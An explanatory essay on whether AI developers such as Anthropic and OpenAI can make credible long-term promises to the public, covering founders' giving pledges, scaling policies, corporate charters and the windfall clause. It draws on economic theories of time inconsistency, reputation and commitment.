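# Can AI developers make credible long-term commitments to the public?

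## What AI developers have promised, and what makes a promise credible

AI developers are the companies that build large AI systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Several have made long-term promises to the public, including that they will share the wealth AI brings in, hold back systems that prove too dangerous, and run their businesses for the benefit of humanity. Whether to believe them depends partly on the people involved and partly on what would make the companies keep these promises once they have strong reasons to drop them. Economists and lawyers have studied this second question for decades in other settings.

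In a recent example, all seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their personal stakes in the company to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that Anthropic repeated the pledge in its S-1, the document a US company files with the securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. The company describes the pledges there as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have no legal force, and their timing, amounts and recipients are undecided, as Canelakes (2026) noted in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The Associated Press valued the pledged stock at $112 billion at the offer price, which is about $16 billion per founder.

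None of this is evidence of bad faith, because a company selling shares has to tell investors exactly which obligations it has, and this promise is not one of them. The founders may be sincere, but the public has only their continued sincerity to rely on.

### Three families of promise

The founders' pledge is a benefit-sharing pledge, which is any promise by a developer or its founders to pass part of the wealth from AI to the public. The most carefully drafted version is still a proposal. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggested that AI firms sign contracts to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, with an indicative threshold of 1% of the world's economic output, currently more than a trillion dollars a year. Firms would owe nothing until their profits grew that large, which may never happen. The donations are meant to help people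 everywhere, including those who lose their work to AI. Donated equity is more immediate. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* that it was committing 5% of its shares to a new fund, which might give to established charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic has set no date for paying anything out.

In a promise of restraint, a developer commits not to do something. These promises usually appear in a safety framework, a published policy on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards or limits. Anthropic released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and based it on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. Such a promise has no set date and takes effect when a model reaches the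 specified capability. It protects everyone a dangerous system could hurt, most of whom have never dealt with the company.

Developers are still making promises of restraint, and some have begun to act on them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On the same day, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. A pause is better evidence than a pledge because the company is already giving something up. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do in the harder case, in which a rival is ahead and the pause has no end in sight. Anthropic's chief executive,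 Dario Amodei, addressed something closer to that case the same month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", a commitment that depends on the company's own opinion.

The broadest promises are about the company's purpose. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared that statement with the mission statements of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found them remarkably alike, although the companies behind them have different legal forms. Google's parent is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a non-profit, moved to a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and then became a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose corporate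 charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' interests. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a trust helps choose its board.

The stated benefit in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which the company must balance against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty is weaker than a duty to put the mission first, because a board that gives the mission some weight but profit rather more has arguably still balanced them. A promise to pursue a mission must be kept continuously and is never completed. The beneficiary of this one is humanity, presumably including people not yet born.

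Some promises fall into more than one category. OpenAI's old profit cap shared benefits, and it was also supposed to restrain the company. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI explained that it had capped shareholders' returns so that it would have no incentive to capture value without bound and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI was unusually frank in saying that it expected to face this temptation and had tried to reduce it in advance. It has since left the corporate structure that included the cap.

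### The vocabulary

Economists call this difficulty time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later. A parent may threaten to turn the car round if the children keep fighting, but driving home would spoil the parent's day too. Promises to share benefits have the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a firm adopting the windfall clause could gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments, at a low expected cost because windfall profits are so unlikely. But the goodwill comes early, so if the windfall does arrive, the firm will owe a vast sum for benefits it has already received.

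A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promisor (the party making it) to keep, even when the promisor would gain by breaking it. A tenant who hands over a month's rent as a deposit, for example, gives her landlord a reason to believe she will leave the flat undamaged. Credibility is a matter of degree, and it does not depend on the promisor being a good person, since a deposit gives even a careless tenant a reason to avoid damage. The party the promise is meant to help, here the landlord, is the beneficiary.

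Three arrangements do much to make promises about money credible: prefunding, vesting and standing. Prefunding means setting assets aside in advance where the promisor cannot freely use them. Parents prefund a child's university fees when they pay into a trust that they cannot draw on for other purposes. A promised benefit vests when it legally belongs to the beneficiary and the promisor can no longer withdraw it. If an employer's pension contributions vest after three years, a worker can resign the next day and keep them. (O'Keefe and colleagues also say that obligations "vest", but they mean that the firm starts to owe money.) Standing is a person's or body's legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. A homeowner has standing to sue a roofer for botching the roof, but a neighbour who merely dislikes looking at it does not.

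### Five questions to put to any promise

1. Is it precise enough that outsiders could see it broken?
2. Who can change it?
3. Has the promisor set assets aside?
4. Who can enforce it?
5. What does breaking it cost?

OpenAI's Charter shows how much a promise's credibility depends on its precision. OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. But it doesn't specify who would decide whether a rival is value-aligned or estimate its chances, so OpenAI could almost always conclude that the condition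 had not been met.

In April 2026, Altman published new principles that left out the clause (*Our principles*, Altman 2026). Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but Altman had not withdrawn the promise. He wrote instead that there may be periods when OpenAI might need to work with governments and other AGI efforts before going further. Outsiders therefore cannot identify a date when OpenAI broke its promise, or be sure from the new principles whether the old clause still applies.

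A promise with an exact number can still be hard to check. The Anthropic founders' 80% pledge has no deadline, so a founder who had given nothing by 2045 could still say they intended to give. Thresholds can also be unclear. When it released version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

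A developer that can revise a promise on its own never has to break it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) introduced a roadmap of safety goals that the company described as public targets "rather than being hard commitments", and the change started an argument about how binding the earlier policy had been. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy included a commitment to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone at Anthropic pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals made none. The writer granted that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later back out. Commenting on the same post on LessWrong, a reader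 replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

That is one person's recollection of private conversations. But if the writer of the first post is right, Anthropic could always revise the policy, whatever its employees said. The policy would then bind Anthropic less than the ropes bound Odysseus, who could not untie them. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework, and it went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. A revision does not necessarily weaken the policy, and outsiders can at least see each change because Anthropic publishes every version with the edits marked.

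The power to change a mission is usually spread among more people, which makes it harder to use and to trace. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees can generally elect a majority of the board, while the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the trustees are a check on the founders only as long as the employees do not side with the founders.

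Two Anthropic promises differ in whether the promised assets have been set aside. The founders still own the shares they pledged. The company has moved its 5% into a separate entity, but Anthropic wholly owns that entity, so the shares are still within the company's reach. It is hard to say what a developer could set aside to back a promise of restraint.

Enforcement requires somebody with standing to sue. Under the clause proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, the body that distributes the money is a party to the contract, so the firm owes its donation to a specific organisation rather than to the world in general. The Charter has no such party. In law, a fiduciary duty is what a trustee or director owes to people who can ordinarily take the matter to court, but humanity has no legal representative to do so.

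The penalty for breaking most of these promises is damage to the developer's reputation, and people disagree about how much that matters. Amodei argues that it matters a lot. He writes that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals become interested in the practice once they hear they have lost candidates over it. But he is an interested party, and his evidence concerns the rewards for adopting a practice. It doesn't show that staff leave when a company abandons one. Lévesque is much less hopeful. She argues that developers need so much capital that they end up resolving every tension in favour of financial interest. Even on Amodei's account, concern for reputation may outweigh a modest financial temptation but not a very large one, and these promises are mostly meant for a time when the sums at stake are very large.

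### Why pensions are a useful comparison, and where it fails

No AI developer has yet had to keep a promise for thirty years, but employers and governments have, through pensions. A traditional pension is a promise to pay a worker an income from retirement until death, so someone hired at 25 may receive the last payment more than sixty years later, from managers or ministers who were not born when the promise was made. Employers and governments have often broken these promises, under many different rules. Researchers can use the surviving accounts, statutes and court judgments to study under which arrangements they kept paying when it became expensive.

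The comparison with pensions is weak in two places, and both make the developers' promises look less secure. First, a pensioner earned her pension by accepting the job, perhaps at lower wages, so an employer who cuts it is taking something she has already earned. Humanity has done no work for OpenAI or Anthropic that would create such a debt. Second, a pensioner is named on a list next to an amount, so she will notice within the month if a payment does not come, and she can join with former colleagues to complain or sue. No individual could say what share of a windfall had failed to reach them. If pension promises fail despite having named and motivated creditors, we should worry more about promises that have none. Even where pension promises hold because the creditors could go to court, that success may not carry over to the developers' promises.

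Another difference favours the developers. Pensions tend to fail when whoever promised them runs short of money, but a windfall payment would fall due only when the firm was richer than any company in history. The firm would then be able to pay, though it might no longer want to.

Promises of restraint fit the comparison with pensions worst. A pension fund can hold shares and bonds to cover future payments, but a company that has promised to stop building something has no comparable asset to set aside.

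## Economic theory: why sincere promises get broken, and what can prevent it

Economic theory can explain why someone who makes a promise honestly, and understands the facts, might still break it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for working this out.

Economists had long argued over whether central banks should follow fixed rules or use discretion, which means choosing whatever seems best at the time. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that discretion can lead to worse results than a rule when people act on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Before that, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule because, as Fischer (1988) recounted, a central bank with discretion could simply adopt any good policy that a rule would lead to.

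Suppose a government prefers that nobody live on a flood plain, and announces that it will never build dams or levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere, and the government would have no reason to pay for dams. But people can see that once the houses are there, the government will think them worth protecting. So they build on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The announcement may have been sincere. A government that cares a great deal about flood victims will find it harder to keep its word than a callous one. A law against building on the plain would solve the problem, because the government would never have to choose between keeping its word and protecting houses.

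A government promises inventors patents, which are temporary monopolies, because it wants inventions, and it gets each invention before it has to keep the promise. Once a new drug exists, the public would be better off if every manufacturer could copy it immediately, so a government that decided each case afresh would cancel the patent. Inventors would come to expect this and put their money elsewhere. A developer that promises to share a windfall is in the same position as the government, because it gains goodwill long before it has to pay.

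Kydland and Prescott wanted to take discretion away from policymakers, but stressed that this was not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". Although they wrote mainly about governments, they noted that Kydland had found the same paradox for a dominant firm whose competitors react to its decisions.

### What a surprise gains and what distrust costs

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the problem to a few lines of algebra. Each year people form an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and agree wages and prices accordingly. The central bank then chooses actual inflation, π. If prices rise faster than people expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more, which the bank and the public both want. But inflation is also costly in itself. With the cost of inflation scaled to one, the loss in a given year is

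L = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

where b is the value of each point of surprise inflation, and a negative loss is a gain. There are three outcomes to compare.

If something binds the bank to zero inflation and everybody knows it, then π and πᵉ are both zero, and so is the loss.

If the public expects zero inflation and the bank can choose freely, the bank minimises its loss, π²/2 − bπ. An extra point of inflation adds π to the loss and subtracts b, so the bank chooses π = b. Its loss is then b²/2 − b² = −b²/2, compared with zero if it had kept inflation at zero, so a successful surprise gains it b²/2.

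But the public can work this out too, so if it knows that the bank is free to choose, it expects inflation of b. The bank's best choice is still b, because expectations don't change how much an extra point of inflation hurts or helps. Since the public expected this inflation, employment doesn't rise, and the loss is b²/2. If b is 4, for example, the bank chooses 4% inflation, gaining 8 if the inflation is a surprise and losing 8 if the public expected it.

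If a bank in this last position chose zero inflation while the public expected b, its loss would double to b², because wages would have risen too fast and firms would cut jobs. So a promisor whom nobody believes may do worse by keeping its word, which is why a promisor can want to be bound. Similarly, if people foresee that an AI developer that cannot commit will break its promise once it has a windfall, they give it no credit for the promise now.

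The central bank in the model already has the same goals as the public, so better intentions wouldn't help. An AI developer deciding whether to give its money away also has an ordinary conflict of interest, because it would benefit from keeping the money.

### When reputation is enough

Barro and Gordon then asked whether concern for its reputation could make the central bank keep its promise without any rule. A simpler model makes a developer's case easier to follow.

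Suppose the public's trust is worth B a year to the developer, through easier recruitment, loyal customers and patient regulators. Keeping the promise costs c a year. The developer values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ is a little below one. The public gives its trust at the start of each year, but withdraws it forever if the developer breaks the promise.

A developer that always keeps the promise earns B − c every year, which is worth (B − c)/(1 − δ) today. A developer that breaks it this year still collects this year's B, saves c, and gets nothing afterwards, so its total is B. Keeping the promise pays if

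(B − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ B

which simplifies to c ≤ δB. In words, the cost of keeping the promise this year must not exceed today's value of next year's trust.

The incentive to keep a promise can be fragile. Suppose B is $60 billion, c is $50 billion and δ is 0.95 (these are illustrative numbers, not estimates for any real company). Next year's trust is then worth δB, or $57 billion, which is more than c, so the developer keeps its promise. Now add a 20% chance each year that the developer stops needing public trust, perhaps because its customers have nowhere else to go. Next year's trust is then worth only 0.95 × 0.8 × $60 billion, or $45.6 billion, which is less than c, so the developer breaks the promise now, while it still needs the trust. Any yearly chance above about 12% would have the same effect.

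The promise also fails if c grows with the windfall while B does not. Suppose the developer has promised a tenth of its profits. If it earns $500 billion, it pays the $50 billion it owes. But if it earns $600 billion, it owes $60 billion, which is more than the $57 billion that next year's trust is worth, so it breaks the promise. B might grow too, since a bigger company has more to lose from a hostile government. A windfall promise that rests on reputation alone therefore depends heavily on whether B keeps up with c, which seems hard to know in advance.

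A developer could break its promise well before the year in which keeping it stops being worthwhile. If everyone can foresee that year, the public will not trust the developer then, whatever it has done before. The developer therefore gains nothing by keeping its promise the year before, so it breaks it then instead. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Barro and Gordon acknowledge in a footnote that their reputation mechanism cannot work if the game has a known end. Reputation is more useful if nobody knows when it will stop mattering.

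Assuming that lost trust never returns may also overstate the promise's strength. In the main version of Barro and Gordon's model, the public forgives the bank after one period. If the developer could count on forgiveness after a year, it would pay at most about $29 billion a year to keep its promise, because the penalty for breaking it would be one year's net benefit.

A more encouraging result of theirs is that reputation can sometimes hold a promisor to a modest promise when it can't hold it to an ideal one. If the public forgives a broken promise after one period, the bank cannot credibly promise zero inflation, but it can credibly promise inflation of b(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). That is about 3% of the inflation it would choose under discretion if δ is 0.95, and a third of it if δ is 0.5. Likewise, the developer with a 20% chance of outgrowing public trust would keep a promise that cost it $40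 billion a year, and the public would gain more from that than from a pledge of $50 billion.

### Ways to bind a promisor

If reputation is too weak, the promisor can try to make the promise impossible to break or attach a penalty to breaking it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, pointed out that giving up options can be an advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to take it seriously. Schelling saw the same advantage in company law, which gives a corporation both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. The second right helps the corporation borrow, because nobody would lend to a company that could ignore its contracts. An AI developer that gave a charity legal standing to enforce its pledge would gain credibility in the same way.

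Burning a bridge only works if the army can't build another, though, and OpenAI was later able to drop its profit cap.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied hostages, which are things of value, such as a tenant's deposit, that a party will lose if it breaks a deal. He observed that credible commitments mostly appear alongside irreversible, specialised investments. For example, if a manufacturer has to build a factory that can serve only one customer, the customer might pay for part of it, which gives both of them a reason to keep the deal.

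Medieval rulers used real hostages, not always successfully. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England held the young William Marshal as security for his father John's good behaviour. John double-crossed him and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued his son, and he was too soft-hearted to carry out the threat. A modern deposit can avoid the problem of a reluctant enforcer if a third party holds it and must pay it out when the promisor defaults, since the beneficiary then doesn't have to decide whether to impose the penalty.

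The size of the deposit is a bigger difficulty. Suppose the developer in the example no longer needs trust, and only a deposit holds it to its promise. Breaking the promise would save it $50 billion a year forever, which is worth $1,000 billion today if δ is 0.95. The deposit would have to be at least that large, which is as much as the full cost of keeping the promise, so the developer might as well have prefunded it.

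Another approach is to let somebody else decide. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a banker has less reason to surprise the public with inflation, and the public, knowing this, expects less of it. But when a large shock hits the economy, such as a jump in the price of oil, the banker worries too much about prices and lets employment swing too far. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker cares about inflation a great deal, but not infinitely. Economists have since tested the benefits of delegation by comparing central banks with more and less independence.

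A developer could copy this by giving the final say over new models to a board whose members own no shares and worry more about safety than the company's managers do. Bennett McCallum, a monetary economist, objected that delegation only relocates the problem, because a government that wants to inflate will also want to dismiss the banker or rewrite the bank's mandate. So an independent body adds credibility only if overruling it is harder than breaking the promise directly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has this weakness if Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing is right.

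### Dividing power: England after 1688

This problem is clearest with kings, who could overrule almost anyone. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that England solved it after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. They distinguished two ways for a ruler to make a commitment, which are to build a record of responsible behaviour or to accept constraints that make irresponsible behaviour impossible. They found that the first had very seldom worked. Wars were expensive and could end a king's reign, and a king who might not survive the year cares little about his credit in ten years' time. In the reputation model, δ falls sharply just when c is highest. A developer that expects to lose a race for good unless it drops its safeguards may likewise care little about its future reputation.

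The Stuart kings had a poor record of repaying their debts. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 from lenders in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million of debt.

After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it could audit how the government spent them. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also began to earmark a new tax for the interest on each long-term loan, so that lenders did not depend on the king's decision each year. In return, Parliament agreed to give King William enough revenue for his war with France, which removed much of his motive for breaking the agreement.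 The English had also removed two kings by then, which gave their successors reason to be careful. North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing, because each side still has a reason to stick to it after making it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which they took as proof that lenders now believed the government.

Historians and economists have disputed nearly every part of this account. Sussman and Yafeh's *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (2006) found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. Their earlier paper, *Constitutions and Commitment*, reported that the risk premium even rose. Lenders seem to have been willing to lend much more after 1688 but kept charging as though the government might default.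 If so, people may take a generation to fully trust good institutions, which is longer than any AI developer has existed.

Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, doubts that dividing power was enough. Most members of Parliament were landowners, who could have gained from a default because it would have allowed lower taxes on land. Stasavage argues that Parliament protected the lenders because the lenders belonged to a wider Whig coalition, whose members voted together on religion, foreign policy and finance. The government's credibility therefore rose and fell with the party in control. In France, a 1715 proposal would have limited royal power in order to make it easier to repudiate the debt. On this view, a veto protects a promise only when its holder wants the promise kept. A developer might have a board, a trust and a founders' voting bloc that could each block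 a change, but they would not protect a promise if all three came to prefer the money they could make by breaking it.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends 1688 as a turning point for a different reason. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life, but it gave William the customs duties for six months at first and later for a few years at a time. Cox estimates that by letting taxes lapse, Parliament could have cut the Crown's annual income by about 7% under James and 69% under William. Parliament also learned to expel ministers who displeased it. By 1700, tax receipts were three times their pre-Revolution average, apparently because Parliament was more willing to grant money that it could soon cut off.

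*Questioning Credible Commitment* argues that public creditors needed several commitment mechanisms, and that parliamentary backing alone would not have convinced them. This seems the safest reading of the history. Cox's idea of a short leash may transfer best to AI, because it works on a promisor whose character nobody trusts. A permit or public contract that a developer has to renew every year would be such a leash, as long as the developer still needed it.

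### The case against binding too tightly

All these remedies have a drawback, because nobody can foresee every situation in which a promise will apply. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* illustrates this with flood relief. The simplest rule is never to offer any, which would discourage building on the flood plain but would be very harsh after a flood that no one could have expected. A more flexible rule could specify in advance how the government will respond to different circumstances.

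Promises of restraint have the same problem. A developer might promise to stop work when its models reach a certain capability, then find that it had set the threshold in the wrong place or that less careful rivals were continuing. Stopping could then make the world less safe. Anthropic gave similar reasons when it loosened its scaling policy.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and procedures that made the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested, for example, that changes take effect only after two years. An AI developer could adopt a similar delay for changes to its safety framework. It could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't drop a safeguard the week it wanted to release a model.

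Escape clauses can even support credibility. In an extended version of Barro and Gordon's model, the value of surprise inflation varies from year to year. The best rule lets the bank inflate in a crisis such as a war but, to compensate, requires unusually low inflation in quiet years, even if that causes a recession. The bank builds credibility when surprise inflation would help little and uses it when surprise inflation would help most. By this logic, a developer that holds to strict limits while they are easy to keep earns some tolerance for an exception later.

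A promisor that may break its promise in an emergency may declare one whenever it wants to. It is also badly placed to judge whether an emergency has arrived, because that is when it is most tempted to break the promise. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a central bank with information about the economy that the public doesn't have. In the model, the best arrangement is for society to set a ceiling on inflation and let the bank choose freely below it. The stronger the bank's temptation to inflate relative to the importance of its private information, the less discretion society should give it.

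AI developers also know things about their systems that outsiders can't easily check, so the compromise has some appeal for safety frameworks. An outside body could set a minimum level of safeguards and leave the company free to exceed it. But setting that minimum is harder than setting an inflation ceiling, because economists can at least measure inflation.

McCallum's more basic objection, which Alan Blinder shared, was that real central bankers often resist the temptation. McCallum argued that a central bank can recognize that systematic surprises are futile and refrain from them. Blinder, who was vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, wrote that he had never felt the temptation there or seen it in his colleagues. Their view is supported by the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve brought inflation down even though this caused a deep recession and no new law forced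 it to act.

This is good evidence that people can keep commitments that require sacrifice, even when no one binds them to it. But central bankers earn the same salary whether or not they create surprise inflation, and their profession admires restraint. The owners of an AI company, by contrast, would personally keep whatever it declined to give away. Restraint over dangerous systems may be closer to Blinder's case, since the people who run the company would also live with the danger.

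### When the promisor becomes stronger than its enforcer

Deposits, contracts and independent boards all rely on a court or government that can make the promisor comply. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, examines what happens without one. The title refers to Ronald Coase's idea that if people can bargain freely and enforce their bargains, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. For example, if a factory's smoke does a laundry more harm than a filter would cost, the two owners can agree to install the filter. In a political version of this idea, a ruler whose policies waste the country's wealth would agree to better ones in return for a share of the gains.

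Acemoglu argued that such bargains tend to fail because no outsider can enforce a contract against the state. A ruler who keeps power can break a promise not to seize the new wealth, and one who gives up power for a pension has to trust the new government to keep paying. The two sides may therefore be unable to make a deal even when both see that it would make them richer. *The Political Coase Theorem* tested this prediction in the laboratory and broadly supported it. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves.

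A developer with a windfall could come to resemble the ruler. If its profits passed a trillion dollars a year, they would exceed what most governments collect in tax. It could try to escape a contract without openly defying a judge, by lobbying to change the law, moving assets to a friendlier country or dragging out the case for years. A government that relied on its systems might hesitate to stop it. A contract signed today, while the courts are plainly stronger than the developer, may have to be enforced when they no longer are.

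This is a reason to transfer assets early. Taking back shares that an independent body already owns is harder than withholding a future payment, because the developer would have to act rather than simply not pay. Early transfer doesn't protect against a company that is beyond the reach of the law, since the independent body's ownership also depends on courts. By Acemoglu's reasoning, transfers last longest when they shift power as well as money, as voting shares do.

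Governments also struggle to make credible commitments. Kydland and Prescott cited proposals in the 1970s to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. The tax couldn't affect decisions the companies had already made, as its supporters correctly argued, but companies that expect such taxes will look for less oil. Similarly, a developer that expects the state to confiscate any windfall, regardless of what it has already given, has less reason to commit to giving. It may want a credible promise from the government before making its own.

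### From the models to real promises

The theory's most dependable conclusions are about whether a change makes reputation protect a promise better or worse. Across a wide range of values, reputation protects a promise less well when the promisor cares less about the future, when keeping the promise requires giving up more, or when the public forgives quickly. But nobody has measured what public trust is worth to an AI developer, so nobody can use c ≤ δB to tell whether a particular company is close to breaking its word.

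Some of the gaps are in the models themselves. Barro and Gordon admitted that they had "no satisfactory way" to decide how long the public's punishment would last, even though the strength of a reputation depends on it. The simple models also treat the promisor as one person with fixed aims. A real developer has founders, investors and employees who disagree. Some of them might resign rather than let the company drop a promise, but a formal model can't predict how many.

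## The windfall clause: its formula, its incentives and its legal weak points

The idea of a windfall clause goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where he proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that a firm could follow this principle by letting its shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and sharing anything above it with everyone. He thought adopting such a rule would cost a firm almost nothing, because it would probably never reach the ceiling. He added that the guarantee would be valuable only to the extent that people could trust it.

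Bostrom imagined that firms would begin with a voluntary moral commitment, which governments might later write into law. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a contract that would be binding from the start. The other party, which they call the distributor, could be, for example, a fund run by experts in health and economics or a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary.

### The payment schedule

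The windfall clause's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each bracket set as a share of world output. A firm gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

If world output is $100 trillion, slightly below the real figure, a firm with profits equal to 2% of it earns $2 trillion before tax and owes $209 billion under the clause.

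| Bracket (share of world output) | Giving rate | Profits in the bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1%–1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1%–10% | 20% | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
| 10%–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,000 billion | $209 billion |

This is 0.209% of world output and about 10.5% of the firm's profits. Because the higher rates apply only to the profits within each bracket, the amount owed rises smoothly and the firm never gains by earning less. Tying the brackets to world output also keeps the threshold from becoming easier to reach as the economy grows.

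The 1% bracket begins well below the level that O'Keefe and colleagues call a windfall. They wanted firms to get used to paying while the sums were small. Early payments would also make it harder for a firm to claim later that it had never meant to be bound. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company with estimated profits large enough for it to owe anything. Apple's profits in 2018, about 0.06% of world output, were too small.

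### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted firms to sign before any of them had a clear prospect of a windfall, while the expected cost of signing was still low. A firm that expects a windfall would be giving away money it already counts on. People also negotiate more calmly before some of them have become enormously rich.

"The Windfall Clause" estimates the cost for a hypothetical firm that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. Under the schedule, the firm would then owe $488 billion a year, which the paper assumes would continue forever. Discounting these payments at 10% a year and multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of about $650 million. That is a lot for a company to give away, but not unheard of. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in cash that year.

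O'Keefe and colleagues also rely on the low expected cost to argue that US law allows the clause. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions but expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, the courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate giving, which is 10% of taxable income. The $209 billion payment above would probably exceed it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should instead consider what the clause was likely to cost when the directors agreed to it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Zuckerberg made more than $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013. That would have been absurd pay for a company valued at $100 million earlier in 2005, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

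The argument seems sound, but no court has tested it on anything like a windfall clause. In the only Delaware case O'Keefe and colleagues found on the size of gifts, one side valued a museum donation at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15–17%, and the court approved it without deciding who was right. They also raise the odd possibility that directors might be allowed to sign the clause but not to carry it out. They expect Delaware courts to reject this reading, since directors often have to make decisions that are reasonable at the time but turn out badly.

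Shareholders would also have to sue early. Delaware courts generally allow three years for such claims, and in a dispute over a ten-year shipping contract, one court held that carrying out the contract did not restart that period. A clause signed today would therefore be hard for shareholders to overturn in 2035.

All this protects a board that wants to pay from shareholders who object, but it doesn't make an unwilling board pay. The board will also have far more reason to refuse once the money is due. When the windfall in the example arrives, the 99% chance of owing nothing and the 41-year wait no longer reduce the value of the future payments, which is now about $4.9 trillion. The firm would gain roughly 7,500 times as much by escaping the promise as it expected to lose by making it.

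### Could the clause make an AI race safer?

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the clause mainly to share wealth. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether it could also stop developers from cutting corners on safety. They extended Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

Each firm in the model has a capability, which is how quickly it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 to a firm and losing is worth 1 − e, where e is the firms' enmity towards each other. If e is 0.5, a firm thinks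 a rival's winning without a disaster is half as bad as a disaster.

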